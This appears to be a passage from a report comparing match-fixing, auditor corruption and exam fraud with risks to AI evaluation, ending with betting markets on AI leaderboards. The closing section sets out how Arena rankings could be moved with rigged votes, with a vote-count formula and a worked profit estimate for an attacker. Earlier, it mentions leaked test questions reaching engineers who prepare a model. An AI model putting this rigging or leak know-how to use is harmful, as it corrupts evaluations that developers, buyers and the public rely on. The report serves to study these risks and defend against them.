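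Lewis and colleagues found a strong causal connection between the sale of data and the growth in betting. How much fixing followed is less certain. Most alerts come from bookmakers, who can't report strange bets on matches that nobody can bet on, so the sale was bound to produce some alerts even if players behaved as before. Alerts from other people, such as players and members of the public, are better evidence. Tennis investigators received two such alerts about the lowest tier in the four years to 2012 and 106 in the next five. But some of that rise may reflect gamblers complaining about matches they had lost money on.

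The federation replied that people were already betting on these matches. Sportradar told the panel that it had covered more than 7,000 of them in 2011, through deals with individual tournaments. But that was about a sixth of the number in 2013, so the sale greatly enlarged a small market.

Between 2013 and 2017, one match in 321 produced an alert on the lowest men's tier, compared with one in 144 on the tier above, where players earn more, so pay alone does not explain where the alerts came from. A likely reason for the higher rate is that better-known players attract larger bets, so a fixer can earn more there, while most players still struggle to cover their costs. The main men's tour had about one alert per 190 matches, but the panel found no widespread problem at that level, so these rates partly reflect how many people are watching.

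Tennis matches are also easy to fix. Only one player has to cooperate, and that player can sell a game or a set and still win the match. Many players sometimes want to lose anyway, because they are tired or want to reach a tournament with more prize money in time. A man's ranking counts only his best 18 results in a year, so an extra defeat may not lower it. A player who already intends to lose gives up very little by taking money to do so. An evaluator who is already convinced that a model is safe would be in a similar position if the developer offered money for a favourable report.

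### Sumo and the eighth win

Sumo wrestlers fixed bouts among themselves without needing a gambler. Each of the top 66 wrestlers fights 15 bouts in a tournament. A wrestler who wins eight is guaranteed a higher rank, while one who wins only seven drops. Duggan and Levitt (2002) calculated in *Winning Isn't Everything* that the eighth win was worth about 11 places in the ranking, compared with three for any other win, and that each place was worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler with seven wins gained about $33,000 from one more, while an opponent who already had eight gave up only about $9,000 by losing. Both were better off if the first wrestler paid the second an amount between those sums to lose.

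In about 32,000 bouts between 1989 and 2000, wrestlers finished with exactly eight wins 26.0% of the time and with seven only 12.2% of the time. By chance, each result would have occurred 19.6% of the time. On the final day, wrestlers who needed one more win got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If fixing explains all of this excess, about half of those bouts were fixed.

Wrestlers might have won more crucial bouts because they tried harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort could not explain. The winner of a crucial bout did unusually badly the next time he met the same opponent, as if returning a favour, but wrestlers who had lost a crucial bout showed no such dip. The advantage in crucial bouts disappeared in three tournaments held during press coverage of fixing allegations, and also when the opponent was competing for a prize. Two former wrestlers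 had publicly named 29 others as corrupt and 14 as honest, and bouts involving those named as honest showed no significant excess of wins.

The favours returned later accounted for only about two-thirds of the extra wins, so the study suggested that cash might have made up the rest. In 2011, police investigating illegal betting found text messages in which wrestlers appeared to sell bouts for thousands of pounds each, according to The Independent's *Thrown open*.

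A pass mark creates the same opportunity in AI evaluation if the people on either side of it can trade favors. Evaluators who take turns reviewing one another's work could exchange lenient reviews without any payment. Sumo wrestlers apparently found it easier to trade wins as their careers went on, probably because they had learned whom to trust.

### Odd scores without a proven fix

In US college basketball, by contrast, researchers still disagree about whether a similar statistical pattern is evidence of corruption. Bookmakers there take bets on the winning margin. If they favour a team by 12 points, a bet on that team pays only if it wins by more than 12. Players on that team can therefore take money to keep the margin down, which is called point-shaving, and still win the game.

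The economist Justin Wolfers examined 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005. According to Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006), favourites as a group beat the bookmakers' margin 50.01% of the time, but teams favoured by 12 points or more did so only 48.37% of the time and fell just short unusually often. In a radio interview, KSUT's *Economist Claims to Have Evidence of Point Shaving* (2006), Wolfers estimated that about 5% of strong favourites were involved in point shaving, or perhaps 500 games.

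In *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, Bernhardt and Heston (2010) then found similar patterns in games without betting lines, where point shaving was implausible. They concluded that the patterns came from teams trying to win. A team with a large lead late in the game does better to run down the clock than to chase more points, which keeps the margin small. *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments* (2018) reached the same conclusion. It estimated teams' strategies from first-half play, simulated whole games in which both sides wanted only to win, and reproduced the suspicious pattern.

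*Failing to Cover* still reports results consistent with point-shaving, by underdogs as well as favourites. But the rebuttal is more convincing, because it also explains why the same pattern appears in games that nobody had a reason to fix. Duggan and Levitt had themselves compared suspect matches with ones that nobody had a reason to fix, which is why their result has held up better. If an AI evaluator's scores bunch just above a pass mark, a critic should first check whether they also bunch there on tests with no money at stake.

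Point-shaving does occur. In January 2026, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 26 people over a scheme that allegedly involved more than 39 college players. According to the indictment, the fixers looked for players to whom a bribe would mean more than their legitimate income, as Forrest's account would predict.

A case from professional baseball is harder to explain by low pay. In November 2025, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging individual pitches. US bookmakers took bets on how fast a single pitch would travel and whether it would miss the strike zone. Prosecutors allege that Clase told gamblers in advance what he would throw and that the gamblers won more than $400,000. They also allege that Ortiz agreed to throw one bad pitch for $5,000. Both men pleaded not guilty.

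Clase earned about $4.5 million that year. If the charges are true, the price was low because the favour was small. Every pitcher throws some bad pitches, and one rarely decides a game. The gamblers could not have bet a fortune on any single pitch, but they could repeat the fix. Major League Baseball responded by getting bookmakers to cap these bets at $200, which makes such a fix less profitable whatever the players earn. An AI evaluator might likewise refuse to change a conclusion but see little harm in telling a friend when the report will come out.

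### Skating judges

Judges and referees are the closest equivalents to AI evaluators, because they produce the result without competing. Their best-known scandal involved no proven cash payment. At the Salt Lake City Olympics in February 2002, a Russian couple beat a Canadian one in pairs skating by five judges to four. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then told colleagues that the head of the French skating federation, Didier Gailhaguet, had pressed her to back the Russians in return for a Russian vote for France's ice dancers. Le Gougne later withdrew this account, and Gailhaguet denied it. The International Skating Union suspended both for three years, and the Canadians received gold medals too.

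National federations choose skating judges, so a judge who annoys their own federation may not be chosen for another Olympics. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares skating with ski jumping, which selects its judges centrally. Judges in both sports favour their compatriots, but the more biased judges are more likely to get Olympic work in skating and less likely to in ski jumping. Skating judges also appear to trade votes, whereas ski jumping judges tend to offset a colleague's bias in their own marks. Some of this may be because the length of a jump is easier to agree on than the beauty of a dance, but that does not easily explain the difference in who gets Olympic work. That difference suggests that whoever appoints evaluators influences them more than a code of conduct does.

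After 2002 the skating union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, on the theory that nobody would pay for a vote they couldn't check. But this also prevented journalists and researchers from checking the votes. Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reform. The union changed the scoring system at about the same time, so secrecy may not have caused the increase, but it didn't solve the problem. The union resumed publishing each judge's marks in 2016.

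Everyone still knew who was on the panel, so a federation knew whom to approach. Hiding the evaluators' names until they have finished might work better than hiding their marks. That would be possible for evaluators who score test answers remotely, but not for embedded evaluators, whom the developer has to let into the building.

Published marks let readers see how much one judge affected a result. At the Milan Cortina Olympics in February 2026, a French couple won the ice dance ahead of the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates. Newsday (2026) reported that the French judge had put the French couple nearly eight points ahead in the free dance, and that the Americans would have won without that judge's marks. The skating union said that judges normally differ and that it had full confidence in the scores. No evidence of corruption has emerged, and an honest judge can have unusual taste.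 But when the top two are this close, a single judge can decide a gold medal, even under rules that limit the effect of extreme marks.

### Referees who bet

A gambler gets more from bribing a referee than from bribing a player. A player can usually only make their own team do worse, while a referee can help either side and doesn't need teammates to cooperate.

In August 2004 Hamburg, a top-division German club, led third-division Paderborn 2–0 in a cup match. The referee, Robert Hoyzer, then awarded Paderborn two penalties and sent off a Hamburg striker, and Paderborn won 4–2. Hoyzer was working for a gambler, Ante Šapina. Over several matches he received €67,000 and a television, while the gamblers won about €2 million. His share was about 3% of the winnings, so a fix can be worth far more to the buyer than the seller asks for it. Fellow referees exposed Hoyzer by reporting their suspicions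 to the German federation, and in 2005 a Berlin court sentenced him to two years and five months in prison.

Colleagues are less likely to do this when many of them are breaking rules too. In October 2025 the Turkish Football Federation announced that 371 of the country's 571 active professional referees had betting accounts and that 152 had bet on football, including seven top-level referees and 15 top-level assistants (Newsday, 2025). One referee had placed 18,227 bets, and 42 had each bet on more than 1,000 matches (RNZ, 2025). The federation banned 150 of the referees for eight months to a year (Bianet, *Turkey suspends 150 referees over betting*). *Betting Scandal within the Turkish Football Federation* (Ozkurt, 2025) describes how the investigation soon reached players and club presidents. In November a court jailed the chairman of one top-division club pending trial in a separate match-fixing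 case.

These figures are evidence that referees bet, but not that they fixed matches. A referee who bets on a match in Spain breaks the rules without affecting the result, and the federation's totals don't show how many bet on matches they refereed. But a referee who has placed thousands of bets has probably lost money, and a gambler who knows about the bets can threaten to reveal them. The federation had either not checked for years or not acted on what it knew, so a referee who bet could reasonably have concluded that the risk of punishment was small.

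### The conditions for a fix, and where AI differs

Forrest's two sides of the market fit most of these cases, but low pay matters less than how much a person stands to lose by doing the particular favour. Clase was rich, and skating judges had little money at stake. The favours they were asked for were small or easy to explain away, or the request came from somebody who controlled their careers.

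| Condition | Example in sport | Nearest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can profit without attracting notice | Heavy betting on minor tennis and football | Trading shares or event contracts (tradable bets on stated events) before a report |
| The seller gives up little | A match that a player meant to lose | A minor test, or a finding the evaluator doubts anyway |
| One person can change the result | A referee, or a tennis player | A lone evaluator, or one member of a small team |
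| A small change crosses a threshold | The eighth win in sumo | A pass mark, or a close race for first place on a leaderboard |
| An innocent explanation is always available | A bad pitch, or a doubtful penalty | A judgment that safeguards are "adequate" |
| An interested party controls appointments | Skating federations | A developer that chooses its own evaluator |

A fix probably does not require all six conditions. Match-fixing in sumo did not need a betting market, and the tennis players had been poor long before the federation sold its data. Demand can change fastest, because a new contract or a new kind of bet can make a result valuable within months, while pay and habits of supervision take years to adjust.

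The comparison with sport is weakest after a suspicious result, because sports authorities rarely replay matches. Hamburg, for example, received compensation but stayed out of the cup. One exception was a 2016 World Cup qualifier between South Africa and Senegal. FIFA, football's world governing body, banned the referee, Joseph Lamptey, for life for fixing the match. According to the University of Liverpool's *Anti-Match Fixing*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the ban, FIFA ordered a replay that reversed the result, and Senegal went to the 2018 World Cup. Even then, the replay was a new match and could not show how the first would have ended with an honest referee.

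A second team can often repeat an AI test with the same model and questions and expect nearly the same score. Because a repeat could expose a false score, buying one is riskier than buying a fixed match. But AI evaluators also do work that a second team can't repeat, such as six weeks of interviews inside a company or tests of a model that the developer won't supply again.

Secrecy works in the opposite direction, by limiting who can notice corruption. Thousands of people saw Hoyzer award the penalties, and other referees could judge whether he had merely made mistakes. When an embedded evaluator softens a paragraph, the only witnesses may be a few colleagues and the developer that wanted it softened.

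## How have auditors, rating agencies and other paid inspectors been corrupted?

Clients have corrupted paid inspectors mostly by controlling who gets the next job, and less often with cash bribes. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where economists changed how pollution auditors got their work and then measured how much the auditors lied.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

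*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. A buyer who relies on an AI safety certificate could likewise check whether the fee would cover the work.

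The experiment covered all 473 factories that had to have these audits in two industrial regions. For about half of them, the researchers chose the auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random fifth of the auditor's measurements by visiting unannounced and repeating them. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers back-checked some of those factories too, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

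Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but back-checks found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors presumably chose such figures because a factory that barely complies attracts less attention than one that reports almost no dust. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

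The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups during the same year, and they reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was prepared to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty factories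 in the unreformed group. Capping their readings reduces the estimated fall by a third to a half, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform made auditors more accurate, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. There are hints that the accuracy bonus and the back-checks both helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but it began at all the reformed factories at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate in factories that still hired them directly, probably because they realised that engineers might turn up there too.

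Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors who got higher pay could simply keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. With back-checks alone, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. If auditors were randomly assigned but had no fixed fee, they would be paid too little to take the samples. This is plausible, but the Gujarat experiment didn't test it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers who made the back-checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

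### Who pays the rating agency

Bond ratings show the effect of payment more clearly. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the large American agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that promised S&P higher fees or came from weaker borrowers.

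Better information could explain some of the rise in S&P's ratings. An issuer that pays an agency may also share private information with it, and issuer-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change. But better information less clearly explains why ratings rose mainly where the fees were high, so a conflict of interest probably explains part of the rise as well.

The ratings of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis are harder to defend. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds. The team that monitored existing deals judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side, but the agency sold the less accurate ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

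Credit ratings can put investments in the right order and still be too high across the board. Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-paid model by pointing out that even among mortgage investments, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But the correct order was little help to investors who bought top-rated mortgage bonds because they were supposed to be almost riskless.

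Making investors pay for ratings would not remove the conflict of interest, because investors also prefer some ratings to others. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position their client already held, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. A business that has already built its products on an AI model may likewise prefer an evaluator who says the model is safe.

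### Rivals and large clients

Competition can make inspectors more lenient, because customers who need a certificate may prefer an inspector who is likely to pass them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Testers with more competitors passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. A garage could therefore learn from lost business that leniency kept customers, without any driver offering a bribe or asking for a favour.

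Testers have more reason to be lenient when they can't compete on price, because leniency is one of the few other ways to attract customers. The fixed fee in Gujarat might therefore have backfired on its own, but it worked alongside random assignment, which stopped factories from shopping around. If a government set a standard fee for AI audits but let developers choose the auditor, it could give auditors more reason to be lenient.

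However, a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if they respond to new rivals by specialising, according to a theoretical model in *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023). AI evaluators that each study a different danger may be in this position for now. A dozen firms selling the same certificate would probably be more prone to corruption, as garages are.

A single large client can influence an auditor as much as competition from many rivals can. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, thought its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen expert who had objected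 to some of its accounting, Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December.

Enron provided only about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived without it. But the Houston partners who worked on the account had much more to lose. Even if an evaluator gets little of its total revenue from one client, the team assessing that client may depend on it too much to be independent.

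### How KPMG learned which audits its inspectors would check

After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board examines a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps its choices secret until shortly before the inspection. In 2013 it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, a board official who had worked on those inspections.

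The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, described what followed in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), and KPMG admitted the facts. Sweet took the list of planned inspections with him when he left the board. He testified that in his first days at KPMG, David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, told him to remember who paid him. Sweet handed over the list. It came too late for KPMG to change most of the files that year, but it let the firm prepare its staff for the inspectors' questions.

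Two more inspectors helped KPMG while seeking jobs there, the SEC alleged in *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2018). Cynthia Holder sent Sweet confidential material before KPMG hired her. In March 2016 her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, whom the board had just passed over for promotion, read her the names of twelve clients due for inspection. KPMG had already issued its opinions on their accounts, but its policy gave staff 45 days to complete the files. Partners used that time to review seven banks' files again and suggest changes. KPMG's 2016 inspection results improved substantially.

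In January 2017 Wada sent Holder his CV and wrote, "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG." A few weeks later he read her the full list for the year. To benefit from it, KPMG's leaders had to warn the partners responsible for the audits, and one partner became suspicious and reported it. Using a leaked list of AI test questions carries a similar risk of being reported, because the engineers who prepare the model have to see it. But an engineer who receives only "practice questions" might not know where they came from.

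No one seems to have paid cash for the lists. Sweet wanted to secure his position as a partner, Holder wanted a job and got one, and Wada wanted one too. *5 Former KPMG Executives And PCAOB Employees Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*, the prosecutors' announcement of the case, adds that another partner told Sweet he would soon be less valuable to KPMG. Inside information loses its value quickly, so an inspector who joins a firm they used to inspect is under most pressure to share it in the first few weeks.

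All six people charged pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. Middendorf received a year and a day in prison and Holder eight months, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). Wada received nine months. In 2022 an appeals court ruled in a different case that confidential regulatory information was not "property" under the fraud law the prosecutors had used. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reports that the government then dropped the charges against Middendorf and Wada, and courts threw out the other convictions. Holder's was the last thrown out, in March 2024, after she had served her sentence.

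KPMG still paid a $50 million penalty. The SEC barred the six from practising before it, and most of them lost their accounting licences. The legal result may leave a gap for AI evaluation, because a regulator's unclassified plan of which developers to inspect would look much like the list Wada leaked. By contrast, leaking a classified government test would break secrecy laws, and courts have long treated a private company's confidential business information as property.

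### Bought exam scores

In March 2019, US federal prosecutors charged 50 people in the college admissions scandal, over schemes run by William "Rick" Singer, an admissions adviser. One scheme raised students' scores on the SAT and ACT, the standard college entrance exams. Parents usually paid Singer between $15,000 and $75,000 per test. He told them to get permission for the student to have extra time, and then to move the exam to one of two centres, in Houston or Los Angeles, where he had bribed the administrator with cash.

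Mark Riddell, who prepared students for entrance exams at a Florida sports academy, flew in to take the test for students or correct their answers after they had left. Singer usually paid him $10,000 a test. Igor Dvorskiy, the Los Angeles test administrator, received about $10,000 per student and agreed to forfeit about $150,000. When parents paid the top price of $75,000, the two men together would have received less than a third of it.

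Riddell knew the material well enough to aim for a particular score without stolen answers. Singer chose scores that would impress colleges without looking impossible for the student, just as the Gujarat auditors chose readings slightly below the limit. The exam companies did not uncover the scheme. Investigators learned of Singer after a suspect in an unrelated securities case told them about a corrupt football coach at Yale. Riddell received four months in prison and Singer three and a half years.

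### Cash, future business or a career

| Evaluator | What it could gain | How the evidence emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution auditors | Future clients | Engineers repeated the measurements |
| Emissions testers | Returning drivers | Researchers compared pass rates |
| S&P | Issuers' fees | Researchers compared its ratings with those of Moody's |
| Arthur Andersen | Audit and consulting fees | Enron collapsed |
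| The audit board's inspectors | Jobs at KPMG | A KPMG partner reported a warning |
| Exam administrators | Cash | A suspect in another case gave a tip |

The main incentive was future business in four of these six cases, a career in one and cash in one. The engineers who certified the Brumadinho dam also stood to lose future contracts, and the World Bank staff who changed the Doing Business data feared for their careers. These cases are not a random sample, and gamblers have paid referees and players a lot of cash. Cash payments may also come to light more often because they leave records.

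Still, the pattern fits Tirole's argument that rewards other than cash become reliable when people deal with each other repeatedly. A factory can reward a lenient auditor by hiring them again the next year, but a parent who wants one exam score can offer the administrator only money. If the same holds for AI, a developer would tend to reward evaluators with contracts and jobs, while a trader who wanted one false result would have to pay cash.

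How an inspector is corrupted also affects what the law can do. The exam administrators had sold a specific result for a specific sum, and their convictions stood. But a garage that passes a doubtful car in the hope that the driver will return has made no agreement for the law to punish.

### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Defenders of client-paid auditing argue that clients pay an evaluator for its credibility. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made this argument in a 1990 case against an accounting firm, reasoning that the firm would lose far more if people thought it covered up fraud than it earned from two years of one client's fees. If he was right, a large firm with many clients has a strong reason to refuse a corrupt one.

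Evidence from Gujarat gives this some support. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the same economists, measured the accuracy of 17 auditors whom factories had chosen themselves. Most underreported pollution, but a few were accurate and still found clients. Auditors in the upper quarter for accuracy seemed to earn about 12% more per audit than those in the lower quarter. Clients of the more accurate auditors also suffered fewer costly penalties, especially if their factories were fairly clean to begin with. Clean factories apparently hired strict auditors to show the regulator that their pollution was low. With so few auditors, the difference in pay could be chance. Even if it is real, reputation helped only a few honest auditors stay in business, and nearly a third of the readings in that market were false.

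Andersen is a counterexample to Easterbrook's argument. A jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm, which had about 85,000 employees, collapsed within months. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The loss of its reputation cost Andersen far more than Enron's fees were worth, so Easterbrook was right about the size of the loss, but the prospect of it did not stop the people who made the decisions.

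One explanation is that a partner can gain from a deal that is bad for the firm, like the manager with a launch bonus in the earlier example. Suppose that a false report has a 1% chance of destroying a firm worth $2 billion. The firm's expected loss is $20 million, more than most clients are worth, so it would want to refuse to sign. But a partner with $10 million in future earnings faces an expected loss of only $100,000 from the same report, and might earn a $300,000 bonus by keeping the client.

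Whether a strict reputation helps an auditor also depends on the audience. Factories in Gujarat looked for auditors known to be lenient, and a strict reputation would have driven most of these factories away. This can happen wherever the client chooses the evaluator and the certificate's reader only needs to see that it exists.

The punishment also weakens when customers have few alternatives. After Andersen's collapse, only four accounting firms were large enough to audit most multinational companies. The leak at KPMG began little more than a decade later. The SEC also found that KPMG staff had shared answers to internal training exams. It found that some had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, and at times passed with less than 25% of answers correct. In 2022 EY, another of the four, paid $100 million after admitting that staff had cheated on exams, including the ethics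 exam for the accounting licence. Both firms still audit many of the world's largest companies.

S&P paid about $1.4 billion and Moody's $864 million to settle government claims over ratings they issued before the 2008 crisis, and both still dominate the market. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a continuing concern that neither reputation nor the threat of penalties deters rating agencies from pleasing the issuers who pay them.

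Reputation probably deters false results best when readers can discover them quickly and take their business elsewhere. Users noticed the Llama 4 switch within days, but an evaluator that wrongly approves the safeguards on an internal-only model may keep its reputation.

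## Can betting on AI results corrupt the people who produce them?

Someone who knows or controls an AI result can profit by betting on it, and nobody else has to find out, whereas corrupt inspectors in other industries mostly needed a client to reward them. OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using its secrets in connection with bets, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer over other bets. No one is known to have changed an AI evaluation to win a bet. The amounts bet on AI rankings currently seem too small to pay for bribing an evaluator, but they may already be large enough to tempt someone who can act alone.

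### How a bet on the Arena ranking works

An event contract typically pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of roughly 40%. The two largest exchanges are Kalshi and Polymarket. Polymarket had been shut out of the United States since 2022 but won a US licence in January, according to Fortune (2026). It also runs an international platform where anonymous traders place bets that anyone can see, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*.

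Polymarket's contract on the best AI model at the end of 2026 pays out on whichever company holds first place on Arena. Under the rules shown on Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, if two models have the same score, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI. If Arena's site is down, settlement waits until it returns. A similar contract for November 2025 depended on the table at noon Eastern Time on November 30. Another contract covered second place, according to Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of November?*.

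When a contract depends on what Arena's table shows at a single minute, people can influence the outcome without falsifying anything. Arena decides when to update the table and developers decide when to release models, so either could change who wins by acting a day earlier or later. Someone who had seen Arena's private test results could profit without changing anything, because they would know which unreleased model was likely to take the lead.

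The November contract on xAI drew $514,000 of trading from 1,302 traders, or about $51 per transaction, according to Polymarket Explorer. That total overstates what a cheat could have won, because the same contracts can change hands many times and a cheat can win only what other traders stake on the other side. The best available guide to that amount is liquidity, roughly the money waiting in unfilled offers. In May 2026, Polymarket Explorer showed $3,952 of liquidity on whether the French developer Mistral would reach first place by the end of the year. The equivalent figure for the Chinese developer Z.ai was $2,134, and only seven people had traded.

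Both companies were long shots, so contracts on the favourites were probably deeper, and all of these contracts may have grown since May. But small markets are normal on Polymarket. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that the average market there had about $109,000 in total trading and the median had less than $6,000.

### Knowing a result and changing it

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two risks that people call "insider trading" on these exchanges. A trader may use confidential information, or may bet on an event they can influence. The known cases at AI companies and auditors all involve confidential information.

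Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI dismissed an employee after an internal investigation. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the employee had used confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, and its finding is not a court ruling.

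The data company Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events since March 2023, many of them on release dates. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. No public evidence connects these accounts with the dismissed employee. It is hard to attribute so much money from new accounts to luck, but one person may have controlled several of them, or outsiders may have spotted signs of the launch.

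On May 27, 2026, prosecutors and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates event contracts in the United States, brought parallel cases against the Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo. They allege that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using confidential search data to bet on Google's annual list of popular searches before the company published it, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Google said he had found the material with a tool open to all its employees, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). If so, thousands of employees could have placed the same bets. In early September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He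 Was Just Gambling* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The KPMG case is the closest to AI evaluation, because auditors see a company's results before the public does. The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), a machine-written digest of press coverage, covers two stories. Federal authorities were reportedly preparing charges against a KPMG employee over trading before one company's results, but had filed none by September 13. Separately, The Wall Street Journal reported that a cluster of linked Polymarket accounts had won 41 of 42 bets on the earnings of KPMG clients, for a profit of about $22,000. No report shows a connection between the employee and the accounts.

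Skill is a poor explanation, because the accounts did no better than the odds when they bet on clients of the other three big accounting firms. They paid an average of 75 cents per contract and won 11 of those 15 bets, almost exactly what the prices implied. The two data firms that studied the accounts disagree about the number of KPMG bets, but both found far more wins than skill or luck would easily explain.

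A trader who analysed the same markets in Eventwaves' *KPMG-Audited Companies are Trading Strangely on Polymarket* found it hard to believe that people with information worth millions would use it to make a few dollars. The economics of crime would also suggest that this is unlikely. If the person behind the accounts had $2.5 million at stake, like the evaluator in the earlier bribery example, $22,000 would be worth the risk only if the chance of detection was below about 1%. Either the person thought discovery was very unlikely or they did not weigh the risk. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake, so small winnings are not much protection against corruption.

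Evaluators who bet on what they know about a test can also end up changing its result. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to fail a safety test and bets that it will. The model then scores just above the pass mark, and one disputed answer will decide whether it passes. The evaluator, who has to judge that answer, will win the bet by ruling against the model.

### What it would take to move the ranking

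Outsiders can also try to change the Arena ranking by voting dishonestly. Two groups of researchers simulated this in 2025. One group worked with Arena's developers on an offline version of the site and found that an attacker could change models' positions with roughly a thousand votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, in which the most efficient strategy improved a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes. Hiding the models' names did not stop either simulated attack.

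The thousand-vote figure is for an Arena without bot protection or other defences. The real site already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect malicious users. After working with the researchers, it began adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. The researchers calculated that such measures would make an attack much more expensive. Min and colleagues also tested several defences and concluded that Arena would have to keep improving them.

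The number of votes needed to win a bet depends on how close the race is and how many votes the model already has. If a model has N votes against evenly matched opponents and gains k extra wins, then on Arena's scale

rating gain ≈ 347 × k / (N + k)

A model with 20,000 votes that is five points behind the leader would need about 300 extra wins to tie. With 100,000 votes, it would need about 1,500. Even with only 20,000 votes, it would need about 8,000 extra wins to make up 100 points.

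Suppose each vote that survives Arena's checks costs an attacker $2, so that 300 votes cost $600. A contract on the company in second place costs 40 cents, and rigging would raise its chance of winning to 80%. Other traders are ready to risk $4,000 against it, about the liquidity on the Mistral contract. The attacker could then buy about 6,700 contracts for $2,700 and expect to gain another $2,700, or $2,100 after paying for the votes. (All these figures except the liquidity are invented.)

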